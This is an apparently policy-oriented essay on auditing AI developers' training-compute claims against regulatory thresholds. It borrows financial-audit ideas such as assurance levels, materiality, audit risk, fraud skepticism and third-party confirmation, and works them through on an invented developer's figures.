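The European Union already requires reasonable assurance in an area with no settled audit methods. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo independent audits of how they handle risks such as illegal content and election interference. Under the detailed rules, auditors must provide a "reasonable level of assurance" and justify the size and method of their samples.

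*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared the first round of reports and found that the firms had interpreted the task differently. EY, which audited Google, Apple, Facebook and others, was the most open. It generally tested 25 items from populations of more than 250, and 10% of smaller populations, with a minimum of five items. If it found an exception, it tested at least 15 more. Its report on Snapchat gave a materiality threshold of 95% and an error margin of 5%. KPMG described random samples that grew with the risk attached to a control, and seems to have used a similar 5% limit for AliExpress. Deloitte combined statistical sampling with its own judgement and mentioned mathematical models without naming them. Holistic AI, which audited Wikimedia, used no statistical method.

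A sample of 25 is small for the confidence that "reasonable" suggests. If 5% of all items were wrong, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors about 28% of the time. An auditor would need to sample 59 items to bring that below 5%. EY presumably had other evidence too, so its conclusions weren't necessarily weak. But the report on another platform might carry the same label after more or less work, and an outsider often couldn't tell.

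A compute auditor would also have to be careful with the 5% limit. EY explained that it counted items as right or wrong because its populations had no amounts attached, unlike the balances in a financial audit. Compute logs do have amounts, and one mislabelled job of 15.4 million chip-hours among thousands of small ones would put the model over the threshold while leaving the share of wrong jobs close to zero.

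### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for AI companies. The levels range from audits of a single system over a fixed period at AAL-1 to continuous checking that can withstand deception at AAL-4. Auditors depend more on information from the company at the lower levels. At AAL-2 they see more non-public information than at AAL-1, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

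Financial assurance levels and AALs both measure how much confidence a report deserves, and a higher level on either means the auditor has taken less on trust. An auditor giving reasonable assurance on a compute claim would need something like AAL-2 access, because the job logs are confidential and the company's own summary isn't enough. Brundage and colleagues list compute allocation among the information auditors should see.

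But an AAL also measures how much of the company the audit covers and whether checking continues after the report. With the financial levels, the terms of the engagement set the scope and any later checking, so an auditor can give either limited or reasonable assurance on the same number for the same 90 days. An opinion on the developer's 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore give reasonable assurance and still fall well short of AAL-2, because it would cover one number and none of the company's safety practices.

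Deception is the other large difference. Financial auditors look for misstatements from fraud as well as error at both levels, but even reasonable assurance leaves some risk that a determined client has fooled them. Wirecard's accounts, for example, had passed statutory audits, which give reasonable assurance. At AAL-4, auditors are supposed to be able to rule out significant deception by the company, which no financial auditor promises. A law that required "reasonable assurance" of a compute figure would therefore set a lower standard than AAL-4, which matters if legislators want protection against a developer that forges its logs.

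### Which level to start with

Companies that can choose usually pick limited assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a survey in which 66% of the S&P 500 companies that published sustainability reports for 2023 obtained some assurance, while fewer than 10% of those in the wider Russell 1000 chose reasonable assurance. Limited assurance is cheaper and faster, and ISAE 3000 allows for users who expect a quick, low-cost conclusion.

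Governments have often started with limited assurance too. Bhaskar and colleagues report that California's climate disclosure law requires limited assurance on certain emissions from 2026 and reasonable assurance from 2030. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB) also has a timetable that phases in both levels for climate reports. A compute law could follow the same path, since a new field needs time to train auditors and build records.

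Immature records are a better reason to choose limited assurance than immature counting rules. Supporters sometimes cite the rules because the subject is new, but ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria for both levels. A developer that has just begun labelling its jobs might fail a test of its controls but still provide enough evidence for a limited conclusion, which would give it a year or two to improve.

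The main objection to limited assurance is that it can mislead. Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, argued in 2024 that it "may convey a false sense of comfort", and the experiments partly support this concern. Officials at a regulator should understand the wording better than MBA students, but they must make a yes-or-no decision about whether the developer's legal duties apply, and a report that nothing came to the auditor's attention is likely to end their enquiries. IAASB allows for this problem, noting that the consequences of a wrong conclusion may be so great that only reasonable assurance is meaningful.

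Limited assurance that is meant to be temporary may also become permanent. The EU planned to move its sustainability reports from limited to reasonable assurance but later dropped the plan, according to ciferi, a website on audit practice. A compute law that begins with limited assurance should therefore state the date when reasonable assurance will take over, as California's law did for emissions.

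Better still, the level of assurance could depend on how close a developer could have come to the threshold. The regulator could judge this from the developer's computing capacity. It shouldn't use the reported figure, because a developer could then get a lighter check by understating its compute. A company too small to have reached 10^26 needs little more than limited assurance that its list of chips is complete. The invented developer had the capacity to pass the threshold, so it should have to obtain reasonable assurance on its claim to be under it. For a breakdown of compute by use, agreed-upon procedures would be the more honest choice until the categories are better defined.

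## Setting materiality for a compute figure

Even reasonable assurance covers only material misstatements, so the auditor has to decide before testing how large an error would matter. Applying financial auditors' usual method to the invented developer without adjustment gives a limit of 3.2 million chip-hours, about a fifth of the amount that would push the model over the threshold.

### Benchmarks and percentages

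The international standard on materiality is ISA 320, and Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), issues a UK version. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), errors are material if, individually or together, they could reasonably influence decisions that readers make based on the accounts. Auditors often start with a percentage of a benchmark, an item that readers watch closely. The standard gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue for a non-profit, and it allows higher or lower percentages. AS 2105, the American equivalent in the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, requires auditors to specify an amount but gives no percentage.

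Audit firms have filled the gap with their own rules. The CEAOB, a committee of European audit regulators, examined 495 audits by the four largest firms. Its *Materiality in the Context of an Audit* (2022) reports that the average percentage of pre-tax profit used to set materiality ranged from 4.8% at one firm to 6.9% at another. The choice of benchmark can matter far more. In the CEAOB's example of an imaginary insurance company, 5% of pre-tax profit gives a limit of €100 million, while 0.75% of total assets gives €2.25 billion.

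A compute auditor would face the same choice of benchmark. Materiality set at 5% would be 3.2 million chip-hours if based on the 64 million the developer reported, and 10.8 million if based on the 216 million it had available. The CEAOB has suggested that standard-setters publish example ranges. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024–2027* (2026) schedules a revision of ISA 320 to start in 2027, but that revision is unlikely to produce a benchmark for chip-hours.

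Auditors plan their tests around a limit lower than overall materiality, because several errors that are each below 3.2 million chip-hours could together exceed it, and the tests will miss some errors. This lower limit is called performance materiality, or tolerable misstatement in the PCAOB's terms. The FRC's *Communicating judgements on materiality and the scope of group audits* reviewed 396 audit reports issued in 2021 and found that the most common setting was 75% of overall materiality, which would be 2.4 million chip-hours here.

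One firm in the British sample used 50% in more than a third of its reports, and one in the CEAOB's survey expects 50% whenever it audits a company for the first time. For some years every compute audit will be a first audit, so 50% looks like the better starting point. A lower limit requires more testing, and halving it doubles the number of records the auditor must examine. In the CEAOB's example, testing a €200 million balance takes 40 items with a limit of €10 million and 80 with a limit of €5 million.

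### Errors that matter at any size

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), considers a company whose errors had raised its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor had concluded that the errors were immaterial because they were under 5%. The SEC's staff disagreed. They did not object to using 5% as a first step, but called it "only the beginning of an analysis of materiality".

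The SEC's Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 lists circumstances in which a small error could be material. For example, the error might turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, increase managers' bonuses or affect whether the company complies with regulations. The last of these applies directly to compute. If a developer reported 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 1.03 × 10^26, the error would be less than 5%, but it would put the model on the wrong side of a 10^26 threshold.

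The staff also warned against assuming that small deliberate misstatements are immaterial, since a manager who deliberately changes a figure presumably thinks the difference matters. A known 5% tolerance would let any developer just over a compute threshold underreport by up to 5% and appear to fall below it.

Judgement can lead people to excuse large errors as well as catch small ones. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, reviews companies' correspondence with the SEC. In most of the cases, managers called an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a lot and in more than one period. Experts who discussed the SEC's materiality bulletin around its 25th anniversary still saw no need to change it (Thomson Reuters, *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality*, 2024). For compute, it would be safer for the criteria to state which circumstance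 decides whether an error is material than to leave that to the developer's judgement.

### The distance to the threshold

ISA 320 allows a different benchmark. It recognises that the main readers of a public body's accounts are often legislators and regulators, who may use them for non-economic decisions. The main reader of a claim under California's law is also a public authority, which mostly needs to know whether the model's training compute is over 10^26 operations.

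An error changes that answer only if it is at least 15.4 million chip-hours, which is the distance to the threshold and 24% of the reported amount. Performance materiality would then be 11.5 million chip-hours at 75%, or 7.7 million at 50%. Raising the limit from 2.4 million to 7.7 million would reduce the number of records needed to search the 152 million unclaimed chip-hours from 127 to 40, using the CEAOB's formula with its confidence factor of 2 and no errors expected.

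The benchmark applies only to understatement, because if the developer overstated its compute, the model is still under the threshold. Researchers who want the total itself might care about a 5% error in either direction. Both ISA 320 and AS 2105 provide for a separate, lower limit on a particular disclosure when readers would care about smaller errors in it.

Understating the reported figure raises the limit, but it also widens the gap to the threshold and so increases the error the auditor has to find. If the developer had reported only 50 million chip-hours and its model was really over the threshold, at least 29.4 million would be missing (assuming the other inputs were right), and an audit planned around a limit of 29.4 million should still find them.

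A more serious problem is that errors in different inputs can combine. If utilisation was actually 40%, the total would be 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer instead left out 6 million chip-hours, the total would be 8.8 × 10^25. Neither error is material alone, but together they put the model just over 10^26. Allowing 12% for each input would be too much, because the inputs multiply and two errors of 12% make 25%. Each input can be about 11% too low, which allows an error of 7.3 million chip-hours and 4 percentage points of utilisation.

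These limits also change during the audit. If testing showed 40% utilisation, the remaining distance would shrink from 15.4 million chip-hours to 5.4 million. Under AS 2105, the auditor would have to lower the limits and reconsider any tests planned around the old ones.

### Why utilisation needs the most testing

Average utilisation of 43.4% instead of 35% would put the model at the threshold, because an error in the average affects every chip-hour in the claim. Engineers also have several legitimate ways to measure utilisation.

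The usual measure is model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the tokens processed per second, times the operations each token requires, divided by the chip's peak speed. Ordinary "GPU utilisation" is a different measure, which may stay high while a chip waits for data. The Commission's formula includes "GPU utilisation" but doesn't specify which measure to use.

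If the developer multiplies a rate defined this way by peak speed and chip time, the peak cancels out and leaves tokens times operations per token, which is the architecture count. The two counts then agree only because they are the same calculation, so the auditor cannot use their agreement as a check.

Chips' built-in performance counters offer more independent evidence, though they measure something slightly different. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a training run on 256 chips for which the software reported 26% utilisation and the counters showed 34%. Most of the gap came from recalculating intermediate results, and including that work raised the software's figure to 33%. Since the Commission's rules let developers exclude this recalculation, 26% would be the right rate. If the invented developer's counters exceeded its own figure by the same proportion,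 they would show about 46%. An auditor who accepted that reading would wrongly put the model's training compute at 1.05 × 10^26.

The averaging period can also change the rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives utilisation during the main training run as 21% in steady operation and 18% when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. Either rate works if the chip-hours cover the same periods. A developer that used the lower rate but left the restart periods out of its chip-hours would understate its compute. If the same ratio applied to the invented developer, its 35% should have been about 41%, and its total 9.4 × 10^25.

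Engineers can also use different peaks to calculate utilization, the measured speed divided by the peak speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured speed of 558 trillion operations per second on each Nvidia H100 chip, which is 56% of Nvidia's stated peak but 70% of the highest speed that a widely used engineering handbook considers achievable. An engineer who calculates utilization from one peak and multiplies it by the other will get the wrong total. If the 10^15 in the invented claim were an achievable speed, but the 35% were a share of a stated peak that was higher by the same ratio as the H100's, the correct total would be just over 10^26.

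An auditor therefore needs the raw readings, the peak, the period and the treatment of recalculation to interpret the 35%. Accountants usually tolerate larger errors in figures that are hard to measure. The SEC's staff cite this principle, noting that a company can estimate its unpaid bills more accurately than its losses from a lawsuit. The principle doesn't carry over well to a legal threshold, which stays at 10^26 however hard utilisation is to measure.

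### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission's guidelines allow a 30% margin on the total compute figure, a tolerance similar to materiality in a financial audit. The margin rests on the provider's "best judgement". The Commission explains that precise estimates can be difficult, for example when made before training is complete. It also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

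The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines For Providers Of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) omits the words "best judgement" from its summary of the rule. Because the rule includes those words, an auditor tests whether the provider had good grounds for thinking the figure was within 30%, rather than whether it was.

The Commission's 30% margin applies to the reported figure, so a report of 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP allows a true total of up to 1.05 × 10^26. The hypothetical developer could therefore satisfy the margin while its model exceeded California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The same is true of any report between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If an auditor set materiality at 30%, the limit would be 19.2 million chip-hours, more than the 15.4 million that separate the model from the threshold.

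At the EU's threshold of 10^25, the doubtful zone starts at about 7.7 × 10^24. A provider that crosses the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and WilmerHale puts the maximum fine for non-compliance at €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, a provider that privately expects 1.2 × 10^25 might be able to report 9.5 × 10^24, since the higher number is within 30% of the lower one. The Commission surely doesn't intend this, and the required documentation should expose it. The SEC's staff objected to much the same thing in company accounts when they criticised figures "subject to a management-directed margin of misstatement".

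Much of the reason for the margin no longer applies once training ends, because the developer then has its logs, so an auditor working afterwards should expect a much more precise estimate. For the hypothetical claim, the auditor must be confident that the true total is less than 24% above the reported total.

### When the claim is close to the line

If the developer had instead reported 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP on the same chips at the same utilisation, that would equal 77.8 million chip-hours. Another 1.6 million chip-hours, or 2%, would take the model over 10^26 FLOP.

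| Reported total | Benchmark | Materiality (million chip-hours) | Performance materiality at 75% | Performance materiality at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 × 10^25 | 5% of reported hours | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 8.1 × 10^25 | Distance to threshold | 15.4 | 11.5 | 7.7 |
| 9.8 × 10^25 | 5% of reported hours | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 9.8 × 10^25 | Distance to threshold | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The 5% rule is stricter than necessary for the lower claim and too loose for the higher one. Distance to the threshold gives the right limit for both, but no auditor could work to the limit it sets for the higher claim. Utilisation of 35.7% instead of 35% would bring that claim up to the threshold, and nobody measures utilisation that finely. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* puts the expected difference between counters and software at one to two percentage points, even without recalculation.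 At 35% utilisation, a single point changes the total by almost 3%.

Ordinary simplifications are also large enough to matter. Beam's developers left out the core operations of the model's attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another, because they made up only about 2% of the total. That is reasonable in a performance report, but here it would use up the entire gap.

Checking more records wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes from how engineers measured utilisation and would remain even if the auditor read every log entry. The auditor could still record 1.6 million chip-hours as the specified amount that AS 2105 requires, but no available test could meet it.

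### Possible remedies

Lawmakers could set the materiality threshold in the law itself. The EU already sets materiality thresholds for audits outside finance, in the detailed rules for the Digital Services Act that Sekwenz and colleagues describe.

The easiest change would be to require developers to report a range. If the invented developer could support a utilisation between 33% and 38%, it would report 7.6 to 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a reader could see that the whole range was below the threshold. For the claim of 9.8 × 10^25, an uncertainty of 3% either way gives 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.01 × 10^26, which crosses the threshold, so the regulator couldn't tell whether the duties apply. Developers would also have a reason to make their ranges too narrow, so the auditor would have to test the width of the range as well as its midpoint.

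Better measurement would narrow the range. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a processor attached to each AI chip that would record how much computation went into each intermediate result and pass on a verifiable receipt. Adding up the receipts back to the randomly initialised model would give the total. This would remove most of the doubt about utilisation, but the processors would have to be in place from the first training step, and the system would need detailed tracking to avoid double-counting. It also wouldn't settle which work the counting rules include.

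Lowering the threshold to allow for error would be simpler. At 7.7 × 10^25, the law would cover a developer whose true total was 10^26 even if that was 30% more than it reported. But the difficulty would move to claims near 7.7 × 10^25, and the law would also cover developers well under the old threshold, including the invented developer if its figure is right. Measuring more carefully would not exempt them.

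A presumption would treat a developer as over the threshold if its reported figure fell within a set margin below it, unless the developer proved otherwise. With a 10% margin, the presumption would start at about 9.1 × 10^25, so it would cover the claim of 9.8 × 10^25 but not the one of 8.1 × 10^25. A 30% margin would cover both. The presumption also creates a new line, and developers will argue about whether they are at 9.0 or 9.2 × 10^25. The stakes there are lower, though, because a developer that crosses the new line only has to produce better evidence. Some developers that are truly under 10^26 won't be able to prove it and will take on duties that legislators didn't intend for them. That seems acceptable, since they are within a few percent of owing those duties anyway and can avoid the problem by planning a slightly smaller run. Legislators would have to set the margin, because an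 auditor has no authority to treat a reported 9.8 × 10^25 as if it were 10^26.

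## Assessing the risk of misreporting with professional skepticism

After deciding what size of error matters, the auditor judges how likely such an error is and whether someone may have tried to hide it, because an honest miscount and a falsified log require different tests. The hypothetical developer may have accidentally miscounted its 64 million chip-hours, but it also has a reason to prefer a total under 10^26 FLOP.

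### The audit risk model

Audit risk is the financial auditor's term for engagement risk, the risk of clearing a figure that is materially wrong. PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides it into parts. Inherent risk is the chance of a material misstatement before the auditor considers the company's controls. Control risk is the chance that those controls fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it. Auditors often multiply the three:

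audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The auditor can change only detection risk, because inherent risk and control risk depend on the company. So the auditor picks a target for audit risk, assesses the company, and works out how much detection risk is acceptable.

Suppose the target audit risk is 5% and the auditor sets inherent risk at 1. If the developer's controls would catch a material misstatement about half the time, control risk is 0.5, and detection risk can be as high as 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5), or 10%. If the auditor gives the controls no credit, control risk is 1 and detection risk can be no higher than 5%. If 5% of records are wrong, the auditor needs a random sample of 45 records in the first case and 59 in the second.

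For the hypothetical developer, 5% is the safer assumption. Its logs are new, no outsider has tested them, and the managers who would gain from a lower total can probably order changes to them.

The PCAOB's *AS 2315* splits detection risk between analytical procedures and detailed tests. An auditor who gives the controls no credit, but expects analytical procedures to catch a material misstatement half the time, could accept a 10% risk that the detailed tests miss it. An auditor can't rely on analytical procedures in this way here, because the unclaimed 152 million chip-hours ran on the developer's own cluster, and the power bill would be much the same whichever model they trained.

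The PCAOB warns that the model is not an exact formula. Setting inherent risk to 1 means planning as if a material misstatement were certain unless the controls stopped it. An auditor who took that literally would learn nothing from a clean test, because it could only mean the test had missed the error. Multiplying the risks also treats them as independent, which fails when managers commit fraud, because a manager who can override a control can often also falsify the records the auditor tests. So the 5% helps the auditor decide how much work to do, but it is not the probability that the developer's figure is wrong.

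### Pressure, opportunity and rationalisation

IAASB's *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements* (2025), the revised version of the international fraud standard ISA 240, lists three conditions that are generally present when fraud exists: pressure or incentive, a perceived opportunity, and an attitude that lets people justify the act. Auditors call these conditions the fraud triangle.

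A developer near a threshold is under pressure to under-report because crossing it would bring new duties. Most of the standard's examples concern companies that inflate their profits, but one concerns public bodies that under-report spending to stay within a legal limit, which is very close to the developer's position. Like the SEC's staff, the IAASB accepts that even a small misstatement made for that purpose may be material.

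The opportunity to misreport comes from the lack of outside scrutiny and from being able to choose how utilisation is measured. The IAASB also mentions people who use shared logins to hide what they did in a database, so an auditor should ask early which shared accounts can edit job labels.

Rationalisation is harder to observe, as the IAASB acknowledges. Staff might tell themselves that the threshold is out of date, that their model is safer than a rival's, or that the counting rules are ambiguous, as they sometimes will be. The IAASB also notes in the standard that earnings manipulation may start with small adjustments and grow.

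Compute could be misreported in the same way. Suppose the true total is 80 million chip-hours, or 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP. A manager leaves out 6 million for work repeated after crashes, 5 million for synthetic data and 5 million for late fine-tuning. Each exclusion has some defence and none is more than 8% of the total, but together they reduce the reported total to 64 million chip-hours, or 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who judged them one at a time might accept all three. The auditor would see the pattern by adding up the doubtful items and checking whether they all err in the same direction.

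Conversely, developers may be tempted to overstate compute to impress investors, like the managers in the IAASB's example who inflate earnings to secure a bank loan. Engineers may also prefer a flattering utilisation rate if their managers judge them on efficiency. If an internal dashboard showed 45% utilisation while the filing used 35%, either the dashboard would be overstating utilisation or the model would be over the threshold.

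These conflicting incentives help the auditor, because a developer that distorts a figure for one audience may have given another audience a different one. The auditor should collect every compute figure the developer has given to investors, lenders, customers and its own board, and ask the developer to explain any differences.

Auditors of company accounts must presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue. They can set the presumption aside only in limited circumstances, for example when the revenue is stable rent from a single tenant. A compute auditor could similarly presume a risk that a developer has deliberately left out chip-hours, unless the developer had too few chips to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations.

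### Neutrality or presumptive doubt

Auditors are supposed to work with professional skepticism. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) repeats the official definition, which combines a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of evidence.

The definition of professional skepticism leaves room for disagreement about what the auditor should assume at the start. A neutral auditor makes no assumption about whether managers are honest. An auditor who starts from presumptive doubt assumes the reported compute figure may be biased until the evidence shows otherwise. The difference matters most when an explanation is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Suppose a manager says that a job of 10 million chip-hours, labelled "evaluation", only tested finished models. A neutral auditor might read the job description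 and accept the answer if it fits. A doubting auditor would also check whether the job saved new parameters, which testing a finished model does not require.

People who falsify records usually prepare explanations for them, and the IAASB warns that collusion can make false evidence look persuasive. These are reasons for suspicion, even though neutrality takes less effort and most odd entries do have innocent explanations. Constant suspicion may also make staff less willing to talk.

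During the consultation on ISA 240, some respondents asked for a "suspicious mindset" and for stronger verbs such as "challenge". According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the board refused because it did not want to blur the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one, which investigates suspected wrongdoing.

The standard is less neutral than that refusal suggests. The IAASB's fact sheet describes a new rule against procedures biased towards evidence that "either corroborates or contradicts" what managers assert. The rule itself forbids favouring evidence that supports managers and excluding evidence that contradicts them, but not bias against managers. Auditors must also treat managers overriding controls as a fraud risk at every company, however trustworthy the managers seem.

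For compute, it makes sense to presume a risk of misreporting without presuming that any particular person is lying. The auditor would always do the extra check on the "evaluation" job, because 10 million chip-hours is most of the distance to the threshold. Because the check would be routine, the auditor could do it without accusing the manager of anything.

### What the revised fraud standard changes

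The revised ISA 240 applies to audits of financial statements for periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, so the first calendar-year accounts it covers will be for 2027. The UK version, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 240*, has the same start date. Neither standard would bind the auditor of a compute claim, but most of the changes are easy to apply to such an audit.

| Change in ISA 240 | Equivalent for a compute claim |
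|---|---|
| Drops the mention of auditors' past experience of managers' honesty, to encourage a "fresh pair of eyes" | Test the second year's claim as if it were the first |
| Requires auditors to understand any whistleblower programme | Ask whether staff have complained about mislabelled jobs |
| Extends the duty to investigate inconsistent answers to everyone the auditor questions, including directors and internal auditors | Put the same question to the research, infrastructure and finance teams |
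| Treats outside allegations of fraud as suspected fraud | Follow up a former employee's claim of a hidden run |
| Adds a final check on whether the fraud assessment still holds | Reassess the risk of omitted chip-hours before signing |

The most disputed change concerns forged documents. A sentence in the old ISA 240 allowed auditors to accept records as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. Accounting firms and professional bodies wanted to keep that sentence because they feared that removing it would seem to expand auditors' duties. Regulators wanted the IAASB to remove the same idea from ISA 200, the standard on auditors' overall objectives, as well. The IAASB deleted the sentence from ISA 240 and left the question of ISA 200 to another project.

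Financial auditors still don't have to run tests designed to find forgeries. They must investigate if they notice something wrong, such as serial numbers out of sequence or a file that someone edited after its supposed completion date. This requirement is too weak for compute, because staff with the right access could rewrite a job log without leaving a visible sign. The compute auditor should extract the log directly from the scheduling system, a technique the IAASB suggests where data manipulation is a risk, and compare it with backups that the scheduling team can't edit.

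### What makes auditors more or less skeptical

Auditors can know all these rules and still not ask awkward questions, and one reason may be how their supervisors treat them afterwards. In an experiment reported in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that evaluators marked down auditors who investigated a warning sign with appropriate skepticism but found no misstatement. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the same penalty in a replication under the same main title, and the remedy they tried did not remove it.

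Marshall, Mullis and colleagues dispute this reading. They ran two experiments with practising auditors and separated the effects of asking the question, finding a misstatement and going over budget. Like Brazel and colleagues, they found that evaluators prefer auditors who find something. But they concluded that evaluators reward success without punishing failure, and that going over budget did not lower the ratings of auditors who found nothing. Their design is better suited to telling a reward from a penalty. Even on their account, though, auditors gain more when their doubts prove right, and most doubts do not.

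Simply rewarding skepticism may backfire. NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) describes three experiments by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer. In the first, 112 auditors with three to five years' experience each reviewed a case containing a minor, moderate or severe warning sign. The researchers told half of them that they had earlier received a reward for reasonable skepticism that took time and found nothing. That half was less likely to act on the new warning sign. In a follow-up questionnaire, they seemed to regard the reward as luck and preferred not to take the same risk again.

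The second experiment repeated the test with 36 auditors and 52 accounting students. The auditors reacted as before, but rewarded students became more likely to follow up. Brazel infers that auditors learn their caution at work, which is plausible, though students differ from auditors in other ways. In the third experiment, with 71 students, the researchers told half that their supervisor consistently supported this kind of skepticism, and these students found and pursued more warning signs.

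Practising auditors seem to benefit from support as well. University of Georgia's *Empowered auditors make for more efficient audits* reports a study in which 144 early-career auditors reviewed the finances of a real company that the SEC had identified as committing fraud. Those who felt more empowered were more likely to find the fraud and spent no more time on the work. But the researchers measured that feeling with a survey, and better auditors may feel more confident. The same four researchers, including Austin and Carpenter, addressed this problem in an experiment that gave some auditors a separate charge code for time spent on skepticism and a supervisor's support. These auditors recognised more evidence of fraud when it was present and did no more work when it wasn't.

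Supervisors differ in how much they support skepticism. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer asked 127 auditors who evaluate junior staff to rate someone who had properly investigated a false alarm. NC State's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* reports that 3 of the 19 evaluator characteristics studied were strongly associated with a good rating: a tendency to suspend judgement, past rewards for skepticism, and experience in a workplace that encouraged consultation. This was a survey, so it can't show that changing a firm's culture would change the ratings.

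Support doesn't help an auditor who fails to notice the warning sign. In *The Invisible Fraud*, Edmonds, Sorensen and Stallings (2021) found that inattentional blindness, the tendency to miss something in plain view while concentrating on another task, made senior audit associates worse at spotting visual signs of fraud during detailed testing. Priming them beforehand reduced the effect. Someone matching thousands of job numbers to machine records could easily miss that one job's name refers to the wrong model.

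Research has found that auditors often fail to change their plans effectively after identifying signs of fraud. *Revising Audit Plans to Address Fraud Risk* (Bauer, Hillison et al., 2021) proposes that auditors may know what evidence they need but fail to use that knowledge when making their own decisions. If that is right, a compute auditor who finds a suspicious job should ask a colleague outside the team what to test next.

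### How often auditors uncover fraud

External auditors have a poor record of exposing fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They credited auditors with revealing about 10% and employees with about 17%. Of the 1,921 cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected for its 2024 report, external audits first detected 3% and tips detected 43%.

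The 3% makes auditors look worse than they are. Most of the examiners' cases involve employees stealing from their employer, often in amounts too small to matter to the accounts, and auditors don't plan their work around those. Both studies also leave out misstatements that auditors persuade companies to correct before publication, and people who stay honest because they expect an audit. Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked at large companies, so their 10% is the better guide. It is still low for people whose job includes looking for material fraud. EY approved Wirecard's accounts for years before the fraud came out.

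A compute auditor should make it easy for staff to report concerns. An engineer who relabelled jobs on a manager's instructions could describe changes that the auditor might never find in the log. The auditor could give the infrastructure team a contact outside the company and interview employees who recently left. Tips can be mistaken or malicious, so the auditor would still need to check them against the records.

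### From attitude to procedure

The most direct way to look for contradictory evidence is to suppose that the claim is false and work out what else would then be true. To pass 10^26 FLOP at the reported utilisation, the invented model would have needed another 15.4 million chip-hours. That is about 7,100 chips running for all 90 days, or the whole cluster for just under six and a half days. Use on that scale should leave traces. Other teams would have waited longer for chips, somebody's budget would have borne the cost, and saved copies of the model might have dates outside the reported training period. The auditor should look for these traces before hearing the developer's explanation of the log, because afterwards it is easy to read everything as support for it.

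Junior staff need specific examples of what to look for. Given what Edmonds and colleagues found about priming, a short briefing on two or three mislabelled jobs would probably help them more than a reminder to be skeptical.

ISA 240 also requires auditors to include some unpredictable procedures in their response to fraud risks, because people who know the usual procedures can hide things from auditors. If the developer knows that the auditor always examines the 50 largest jobs, it can split 15.4 million chip-hours into 1,000 jobs of 15,400 each. The IAASB's suggestions include unannounced visits, different sampling methods and tests of items that would normally be too small to matter. A compute auditor could choose a day at random and ask for every job that ran on it, or question an engineer whom the developer had not put forward. Data centres have strict security, so the contract should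 give the auditor the right to make surprise requests without specifying their content or timing.

Finally, the auditor should write down why they accepted each explanation. Suppose the developer says that 6 million chip-hours labelled "research" went into experiments for a later model. The file should record who said so, what evidence supports it, what would have disproved it and whether the auditor looked for that. It would be a reason to accept the explanation if the later model has its own saved files with matching dates, but "the manager seemed credible" would not be enough. These notes would also help a junior auditor whose question led nowhere, since a supervisor could judge the question by what the auditor knew at the time.

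Before signing, the auditor can go through the notes and add up the chip-hours supported only by the developer's word. If the total exceeds 7.7 million, the stricter working limit for this claim, the auditor doesn't yet have enough evidence for an opinion and needs more from outside the company.

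## Asking third parties to confirm compute

Auditors get much of their outside evidence by writing to a bank, customer or supplier to ask what its own records show. They call the answer an external confirmation and the third party the confirming party. American auditors have had to confirm customers' debts since 1939, when the accounting profession brought in the rule after the McKesson & Robbins fraud. The auditors in that case missed invented inventory and invented customer debts, and had not written to the supposed customers (PCAOB, 2023).

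The same method could establish how many chips a developer rented and for how long. It is much weaker at establishing how many of the invented developer's 216 million chip-hours went into one model, which matters most in that example.

### From request to reply

The American rules on confirmation are in the PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. The international equivalent is ISA 505, which Britain's Financial Reporting Council adapted in its *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023). Both standards cover financial statements, so a compute auditor would be borrowing the procedure.

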